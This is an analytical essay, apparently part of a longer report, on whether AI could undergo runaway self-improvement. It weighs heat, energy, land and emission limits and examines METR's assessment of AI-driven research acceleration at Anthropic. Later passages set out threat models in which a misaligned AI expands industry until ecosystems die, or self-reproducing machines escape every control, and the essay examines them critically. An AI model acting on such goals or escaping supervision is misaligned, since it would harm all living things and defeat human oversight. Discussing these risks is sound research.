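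The leading example from biology is harder to assess. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show what the enzymes do, but not who had the idea. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude began with facts that had taken people years to collect, and the discovery is weak evidence of how fast AI could have made it without those facts.

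The contrast between hundreds of manuscripts and a single disputed discovery fits the idea that AI advances fastest where nobody has to wait for an experiment. But both companies chose which results to announce, and biologists take much longer to confirm a claim than a proof checker does, so some of the difference may come from delays in reporting.

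## Checking whether training stays compatible with Earth's ecosystems

AI that could solve every task limited by intelligence would still need electricity, cooling, chips and the mines that supply chip factories. The seventh assumption is that capability can rise to vastly superhuman levels without this industry damaging ecosystems or governments having to cap growth to protect them. If the assumption is wrong, runaway self-improvement either badly harms ecosystems or stops early.

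The assumption has to cover using models as well as training them, since both need the same kinds of chips and power. How much they strain ecosystems depends mostly on whether AI progress comes from better software, better chips or more chips.

### Software, better chips and more chips

Forethought treats these as three feedback loops. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and mine the raw materials for them. Each row of the table includes the loops in the rows above it.

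| Route | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates once AI does the work | Strain on ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 10^12-fold | about 50 per cent | Little beyond today's, on a fixed stock of chips |
| With better chips | 10^18-fold | about 75 per cent | Replacing old chips, possibly with no extra power |
| With more chips | 10^23-fold using energy captured on Earth | about 90 per cent | Rises with every factory, mine and power station |

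Forethought's figures are rough, and its probability estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so the route it considers most likely to accelerate is also the one governments would have most reason to restrict. It doesn't expect scarce raw materials to stop the third loop, because innovation has more than made up for past scarcities. That argument is reasonable for the price of copper, but it doesn't address the loss of forest where the copper is mined.

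### The present footprint

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average power draw of 55 gigawatts (GW). Consumption grew by 17 per cent that year across all data centres and by 50 per cent in those that focus on AI.

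The IEA first projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency's November outlook raised this to 1,000 TWh, with AI-focused centres responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, which had a combined capacity of about 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when complete. It estimates that the largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as two million households, or about 2 GW by its own conversion.

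Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If every data centre got rid of all its heat this way, the total for 2025 would be roughly 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, less than 0.02 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw each year. Power stations and chip factories also use water, so the full figure is higher. In a dry river basin, local demand matters more than the global share. One 2-GW site cooled this way would evaporate about 70 million litres a day, roughly what 400,000 people use at home. Operators can cool without evaporation, but this usually takes more electricity.

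The land requirement is also small so far. A good solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so supplying 55 GW would take about 5,500 square kilometres, a little over twice the area of Luxembourg. None of these figures is close to a global ecological limit, but a runaway that expands chip production could multiply them many times.

### The heat limit

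Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, even if the source of the electricity emits no carbon dioxide. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so one watt of heat per square metre would add up to 510 terawatts (510 trillion watts). That is about 9,200 times the present power use of data centres, which would have to double about 13 times to reach that level.

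*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with sunlight using a simple energy balance. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, but because the Earth is a sphere, the average over its whole surface is a quarter of that. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre. One extra watt per square metre therefore adds about 0.4 per cent to the heat the planet has to get rid of.

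A warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The temperature rises until the outgoing heat matches the incoming heat again, which gives:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. With a Q of 1, the warming is 0.3 °C.

This estimate is probably too low because the equation treats the atmosphere as fixed. In reality, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam put in 1.2 watts, a value from an earlier study of large industrial regions, and got 0.36 °C of warming. That study's climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Standard estimates for carbon dioxide suggest about 0.8 °C of eventual warming for each extra watt.

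All the energy people use today adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity add about 2.7, nearly seventy times as much. Waste heat hardly affects the global climate now, and data centres produce only a small part of it.

Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models they cite. By their equation, about 20 watts per square metre would produce that much warming. Warming of about 42 °C, which would take about 172 watts per square metre, could lead the planet to lose much of its water. They calculate that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

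If data-centre power kept growing by 17 per cent a year, its heat would reach one watt per square metre in 58 years. If power doubled every year, as it might in a runaway with rapid industrial expansion, that would take 13 years, and the 6 °C point would follow a little over four years later. At that rate, cutting the heat per unit of useful work tenfold would delay both dates by only about three years. Anyone who waited until waste heat was noticeable before restricting it would have very little time left.

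How soon growth reaches the limit also depends on how the electricity is generated. A typical nuclear power station releases about two units of heat for every unit of electricity, so total heat would be three times as large and growth would reach the limit about one and a half doublings sooner. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, since the rest of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam find that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add only 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

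Real panels lose most of this advantage on bright ground. If a black panel converts 20 per cent of the light into electricity and covers ground that would have reflected 30 per cent, it adds 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Over dark ground that reflects 10 per cent, it adds only half a unit. A desert is therefore a worse place for solar farms than it seems, at least in terms of heat.

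### How much computing fits under the limit

A cap on heat limits power, not intelligence. The amount of computing under the cap depends on how much each joule of energy can do, and the theoretical limit is very high. Jafari and colleagues use Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

In this formula, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so 510 TW could power about 1.8 × 10^35 bit erasures per second.

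Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times more efficient with the current kind of technology, and about a million times more efficient if they approached Landauer's limit. The table shows how much computing each improvement would allow, relative to today's data centres.

| Average power | Today's chips | 100 times more efficient | Near Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 GW, as in 2025 | 1 | 100 | 1 million |
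| 510 TW, or one watt per square metre | 9,200 | 920,000 | 9.2 billion |

Better chips could therefore provide about 20 doublings of computing with no extra power, compared with 13 from using more power until heat reaches one watt per square metre. Better algorithms would add to either gain.

The human brain is evidence for the same point and doesn't depend on a forecast about chips. At 20 watts each, 2.8 billion brains would use about 55 GW. If machines became as efficient as brains, today's data centres could run the equivalent of billions of workers without using more electricity.

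Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle use less energy. Cooling a chip far below room temperature lowers the limit for the chip itself, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

The heat limit therefore rules out unlimited growth on Earth, but it still allows vastly superhuman AI if software and chips can improve anywhere near as much as Forethought thinks.

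### Limits that come sooner

The same growth would affect ecosystems in other ways long before its waste heat noticeably warmed the planet. The table holds power per unit of computing at today's level, and the heat figures exclude losses at power stations.

| Data-centre power compared with 2025 | Doublings | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | The IEA's projection for 2030 |
| 67-fold | 6.1 | As much electricity as the whole world generates now |
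| 100-fold | 6.6 | About 19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, if gas supplies the power |
| 270-fold | 8.1 | Solar farms on 1 per cent of all land, if the Sun supplies it |
| 9,200-fold | 13.2 | Waste heat of one watt per square metre |
| 25,000-fold | 14.6 | Waste heat equal to today's greenhouse forcing |
| 190,000-fold | 17.5 | 6 °C of warming from heat alone |
| 1.6 million-fold | 20.6 | 42 °C of warming from heat alone |

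Carbon dioxide is the first global limit. At a hundredfold increase, gas-fired data centres would emit about half as much carbon dioxide as all fossil fuel use does now, while their waste heat would add only about 0.02 watts per square metre. There is little room for these extra emissions. Governments' stated policies already lead to about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, and policies in force by August 2026 lead to about 2.9 °C, according to the IEA projections in Down To Earth's *COP31*.

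The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, still only about 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. But their growth is increasing the use of fossil fuels. By 2030, gas is likely to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half of it in China, according to the IEA's November report, cited in Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. In the European Union, renewables should supply nearly 70 per cent of data centres' electricity.

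Developers could avoid most of the carbon dioxide by using solar power, but the panels would need land. The 1 per cent in the table is about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Mongolia. Some of the panels could go on roofs and already damaged ground. The rest would have to replace farmland or habitats, including deserts.

Forethought's physical limit for chip production is far higher than this. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused centres used a little over a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, or about 20 GW. If the number of AI chips grew 100,000-fold and each used as much power as now, they would need about 2,000 TW. Generating that much with today's solar farms would take more land than Earth has. Nuclear or fusion power would need much less land but would add at least four watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, more than greenhouse gases do now. More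 efficient panels and chips would help, but production on this scale doesn't look compatible with existing ecosystems.

Local grid limits are already slowing data centre construction. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can currently supply, Asianet Newsable reports. Renewable power projects usually take one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*.

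These obstacles slow the industry but don't necessarily protect nature. American developers who can't get a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas power at data centres by 2030, and says that to keep the supply reliable, developers have to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than they need. A rule that limited total emissions or habitat loss would be harder to get around.

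### Whether software can keep the footprint small

If AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, it could become far more capable without using more electricity. This is the best case for compatibility with Earth's ecosystems, and physical calculations support it, at least for a short burst.

Experience so far gives less reason to expect companies to stop buying chips. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But electricity use in AI-focused data centres still rose by half in 2025. If the kinds of task had stayed the same, the centres would have had to do at least 15 times as much work. People also switched to uses such as video generation and coding agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

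Better software makes each chip more useful, which can make buying more chips more attractive. A company whose AI had just become a thousand times more efficient could earn far more from a new data centre than before. Software progress can keep the footprint small only if demand runs out, chips remain hard to get or someone enforces a cap. The seventh assumption is that no cap is necessary, and no evidence from the past few years supports that for growth over many cycles.

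### Whether computing can move off the planet

Data centres in orbit could use sunlight that misses the Earth and radiate their heat into space. Balbi and Lingam list three possible futures for a technological species: extinction through relentless growth, a switch to little or no growth, and expansion into space. The computing itself would have to move to orbit, because power sent down to Earth would end up as heat here.

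A centre that used 1 GW would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25 per cent efficiency. It would also need at least 1 square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, since there is no air or water to carry heat away. Halving the radiators' absolute temperature would halve Landauer's limit, allowing more erasures per joule. But it would also cut the heat each square metre gives off to a sixteenth, so each erasure would need eight times the radiator area.

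Suppose everything together weighed one kilogram per square metre of panel, which would be very light. Rockets carrying 100 tonnes each could put up 1 GW in about 30 launches. Replacing all of today's data centres would take about 1,600 launches, which is a huge project but not an absurd one. Moving 510 TW into space would take about 15 million launches, or 41 years at a thousand a day. At that scale, the panels and chips would have to be made from material already in space, which requires an automated mining and manufacturing industry that doesn't exist.

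If such an industry existed, Earth's heat limit would no longer constrain AI. Forethought estimates that capturing the Sun's whole output would power about a billion times as many chips as energy captured on Earth. But the first factories and launch sites would be on Earth, and a fast expansion would strain ecosystems most while it was still building them. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a species could expand into space without first facing the dangers of growth on its home planet.

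They also mention shading the planet with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. The planet would have to absorb 0.4 per cent less sunlight to offset one watt of waste heat, and almost 9 per cent less to offset the 20 watts that would otherwise cause 6 °C of warming. Plants would lose some of that light, which might change the ecosystems even if they stayed cool enough.

### Whether AI would solve clean energy

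A more common hope is that AI will offset its footprint by helping people generate clean power and waste less energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times the electricity data centres are expected to use in 2030.

The saving depends on people adopting the technology, and a lack of intelligence is not the main barrier to that. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest problem was a shortage of digital skills. Many also have fragmented data and worry about privacy and cybersecurity, and only 10 per cent of the world's electricity use is covered by policies that open electricity data to others. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* concludes that, for now, AI's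 energy demand is growing faster than the use of these solutions. The agency also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving.

Much more capable AI might do better, for example by designing a cheap fusion reactor. This relies on the assumption that AI solves every task limited by intelligence. That assumption covers designing the reactor but not building ten thousand of them.

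Cheap fusion would end the need for gas and spare a lot of land, which would move the limit on growth from about 7 doublings to about 13. Waste heat would then be the limit, and growth might reach it sooner because energy would be so cheap. Clean energy would make a moderate expansion much safer for ecosystems, but unlimited expansion on Earth would still be unsafe.

### Whether machine industry would displace the biosphere

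The hopeful positions assume that somebody in charge wants ecosystems to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with present methods probably wouldn't want this. They say that developers can't reliably choose what such a system ends up pursuing, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and matter. The AI would therefore keep expanding its industry, and living things would die as a side effect.

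The heat calculation shows that one step of this argument is physically possible. A machine industry that tolerated higher temperatures than animals do could keep growing past the point where ecosystems collapse. This would take about 18 doublings of power from today's level, with nobody able to stop the growth, but no exotic technology.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a claim about human extinction needs separate evidence for each stage: how the harm starts, how it spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why survival or recovery then fails. Severe damage at one stage doesn't prove that the next will follow. By the same standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about ecosystems has to be supported by showing that the AI's goals would leave no room for life, that it would control mines and power stations despite human resistance, and that it would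 choose to expand on Earth.

Critics often dispute the last of these. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could expand into space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with no concern for life would have no reason to make even that small sacrifice. He is right that the size of the sacrifice doesn't settle the matter, but it does mean that a fairly weak concern for living things could be enough to protect them once the AI's industry was in space. Such a weak concern would offer less protection at the beginning, when the nearest materials and factories are all on Earth.

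Another argument, known as substrate-needs convergence, does not depend on the AI's goals. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself needs different conditions from living things, such as extreme heat for refining metals and chemicals that are poisonous to cells. Some versions will happen to spread better than others, so over time they will become more common and change their surroundings toward the conditions they need, whatever their designers intended. Landry and Ellen conclude that no control system can prevent this forever.

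This works much like natural selection, so it requires machines that reproduce without people, differences between them that persist, and controls too weak to remove the ones that spread. Suppose one machine in a million escapes a limit on growth and its descendants double in number every year. After 20 years, they would be as numerous as all the others. But if inspectors shut down more than half of the escaped machines each year, their number would shrink. Machines can also check copies of their designs for errors far more strictly than cells check DNA, which would leave fewer differences for selection to act on.

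The argument identifies a real danger for a self-reproducing industry that nobody supervises, but it doesn't show that supervision must fail. It also has little bearing on AI that depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, as every AI system does today. A software-only acceleration would not by itself change that dependence, but automating mines, factories and power stations would. That automation would also add most of the heat, land use and emissions.

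## Checking the measurements for signs of a runaway

To show that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, measurements would have to establish that AI progress had sped up and stayed faster, that AI was the cause rather than extra chips and staff, and that the acceleration continued once companies stopped adding them. The best evidence so far suggests that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But its other inputs were still growing, so this evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue without that growth.

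It takes more than a year of data to show that a speed-up lasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount, so a steady rise in the index already represents exponential growth. If the index then gains 30 points in one year, it might continue in any of these ways.

| What is happening | Points gained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
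|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting doubling of speed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Continuing acceleration | 30 | 60 | 120 |

After one year, nobody could tell which row they were in.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

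### How much of the work AI does

AI companies often report what share of their work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much faster the work goes. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025.

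If coding takes up 30 per cent of a research project and AI does nine-tenths of the coding instantly, the project takes 27 per cent less time, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. But if people need as long to check the AI's code as they would have needed to write it, the project is no faster. The share of coding done by AI also can't go above 100 per cent, so it would stop rising even if research kept accelerating.

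Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's part in each kind of research work, not only coding, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this level covered 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

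That is a big change in six months, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster research became. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the rest, or lower, because people still oversee the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

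OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own measurements, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Such a system can still save a lot of time, but how much depends on how long the interventions take, which a success rate doesn't measure.

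### From more code to more research

Anthropic also counts how much code its engineers merge. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as much per day as engineers did between 2021 and 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa thinks the number is still informative. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is as good as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He says this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

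A common formula shows how much depends on the quality of the code:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is coding's share of the job. If s is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If each line of AI-written code is half as useful as a line was before, the useful amount of code rises only fourfold, and output rises by about 60 per cent.

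There is some reason to expect lower quality. METR's *Notes* describe a test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic checks. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code from recent agents that passed those checks. Anthropic counts only accepted code, so this problem should affect its figure less, though accepted code can still be longer than necessary.

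Outside the AI companies, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of software products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code led to more research at the same rate as code led to more releases in that study, its research output would have risen by about 70 per cent. This comparison is rough because a software release is not a research result, but the estimate is much closer to a twofold increase than an eightfold one.

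### What the staff say

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model in October estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The fourfold gain used in the earlier calculation was the median answer from 130 employees in March.

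METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from interviews and informal Slack polls, where people gave quick guesses about themselves. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's reliance on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

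Like the fourfold figure, the October answers may describe only how much faster people do their own tasks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a true fourfold gain would mean. AI assistance would have to help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff, without AI, could do everything from coding to meetings four times as fast. According to the essay, a gain that large is very unlikely.

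Experiments should give better evidence than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR's second trial with software developers included 10 people from its original study and 47 new ones. Among the new developers, METR (2026) measured only a 4 per cent difference between working with and without AI, which could easily have been due to chance. But some developers and tasks had dropped out of the comparison, and AI may have sped those up much more. Developers who gain the most from AI have the most reason to refuse to work without it. METR concluded that AI had probably sped up developers by late 2025, but that the trial couldn't show by how much.

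### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on headcount, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and unreleased models' scores. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

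METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team still had disagreements, but most who worked on the project shared the main conclusion.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

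The confidence interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

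The result is more surprising because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Genewein and colleagues' growth estimates imply that roughly half of earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power kept contributing at its old rate while the overall rate of progress doubled, the rate of progress from better methods must have tripled. If the overall rate rose only 1.4-fold, the rate from better methods nearly doubled.

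Extra staff, better data or a lucky discovery could also have caused some of this. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but says the figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The table applies the 80 per cent figure to different estimates of the speed-up.

| Speed of progress compared with before | Speed if AI's contribution were removed | How many times faster AI makes it |
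|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last column shows how much AI helps with research now. A runaway needs that help to keep growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, but METR's measurement covers too short a period to show whether it will. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making discoveries on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

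METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in its present one. METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change in pace look bigger. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical usefulness.

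### What Anthropic kept secret

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR says the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

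Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if the secrets are new training methods, but a growth rate without an explanation seems unlikely to help a competitor much.

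McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. His agreement adds some support because he can see the missing evidence, but he works for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want outside checks. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

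The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but readers could easily take "not yet" to mean a much lower number. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

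Later estimates were higher. The September system card (a safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then found 1.9. These numbers don't show that research accelerated from one month to the next. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

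### Measurements from outside the companies

Public scores look steadier. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its speed in October 2025, the best public score should have risen by much more.

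Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find an earlier acceleration. Epoch fitted straight lines and faster-growing curves to four measures of capability, then checked which predicted later results better. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch linked this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did not invent it, so this acceleration alone is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

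Progress at Anthropic could be speeding up even if a public index rises at a steady rate. Companies keep some of their best models unreleased, and the case for acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when those models are included. The released models alone could be read as showing a jump with Claude Mythos Preview but no lasting change in speed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests the jump may have come partly from a larger model or from tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

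A company that is catching up with its competitors can also appear to be accelerating. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year while one company, starting from the same score, gains 12. After two years the company is 6 points behind. If it draws level in the third year, it gains 21 points that year, 1.75 times its earlier rate, even though the industry's best score hasn't accelerated. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with some catching up, but it also suggests that catching up may not explain all of the acceleration.

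METR's time horizon shows faster growth but is running out of range. Understanding AI gives the main figures.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

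The doubling time has halved, as it would if progress were accelerating. But a few models can make a noisy trend look smooth. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but that pair alone is not enough to show that horizons now double every two months.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and said in May that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. When a model completes almost every task, its score depends on the few it fails. METR could add tasks that take people weeks, but it would have to pay experts to attempt them and find reliable ways to grade the results. If horizons had kept doubling every three months, they would have reached about 100 hours by November 2026, far beyond what the tests can measure.

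Open-ended research is harder to score and shows less progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models might do better. But these cases show how an AI could write all of a project's code without producing research that experts accept, and AECI could easily miss that weakness.

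### Fitting the numbers together

Converting these measurements into the speed of overall progress removes most of the disagreement between them. Suppose, as before, that labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest. If AI really makes staff 12 times as productive, research effort rises about 2.3-fold, the cube root of 12. If this makes progress from better methods 2.3 times as fast, and the speed of progress from more computing power stays the same, overall progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast.

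That is close to the 1.7 in the Haiku card and not far from METR's 1.9, so the twelvefold answers are compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. But the agreement may be partly luck, since the 12 comes from quick guesses and the calculation assumes that extra effort is never duplicated.

If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled while its training compute has grown at the old rate, better methods now make its models nearly thirty times as efficient each year, up from about three times. With a return to research of 1, research effort has to grow just as quickly to keep up that pace. New chips and new staff provide part of that growth. Without them, AI would have to provide all of it, through better ideas, more copies or experiments that need less compute, and it would have to provide even more for progress to keep speeding up.

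Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether AI is close to doing that. The published evidence fits the earlier estimates, in which the loop helps research a great deal but is still below the threshold of about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point on the index. METR's 80 per cent doesn't contradict this, because AI can cause most of an acceleration that would still fade without more chips. The redacted evidence might support a stronger or weaker loop.

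Measurements of acceleration at Anthropic make a short burst considerably more likely, and a mild one may have already begun. They provide much less support for a long software-only acceleration, and very little for a full runaway, because they cover about a year at one company, and mostly tasks that a computer can check.

### The data that would decide

The simplest useful experiment would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. According to The Decoder, METR considers this hard to organise but extremely informative. The trial with software developers suggests that a company would have to assign whole projects at random and stop people from withdrawing the projects they most want to use AI for. It should also have experts judge the finished research without knowing whether the team used AI, since counting code or passed tests would repeat the problems of the existing measures.

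This would measure how much AI helps now. A company could test whether that help could sustain itself by giving a team a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips for a year. The team could use each new model as soon as it was ready, but would have to build those models within its own chip supply. Otherwise, its results would include improvements made elsewhere with extra chips. If the team's efficiency gains accelerated, that would be the first direct evidence of a self-sustaining loop. If they slowed, the size of the slowdown would show how much the company's usual progress depends on growth in chips and staff.

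Companies could publish some of the necessary data without running an experiment. To check whether progress was outpacing its inputs, an outsider would need research compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency for each quarter, together with scores for unreleased models and the generation times that Ord wants companies to report. An index of these quantities, with the first quarter set to 100, would be enough for this check and would disclose much less than publishing the methods behind the progress.

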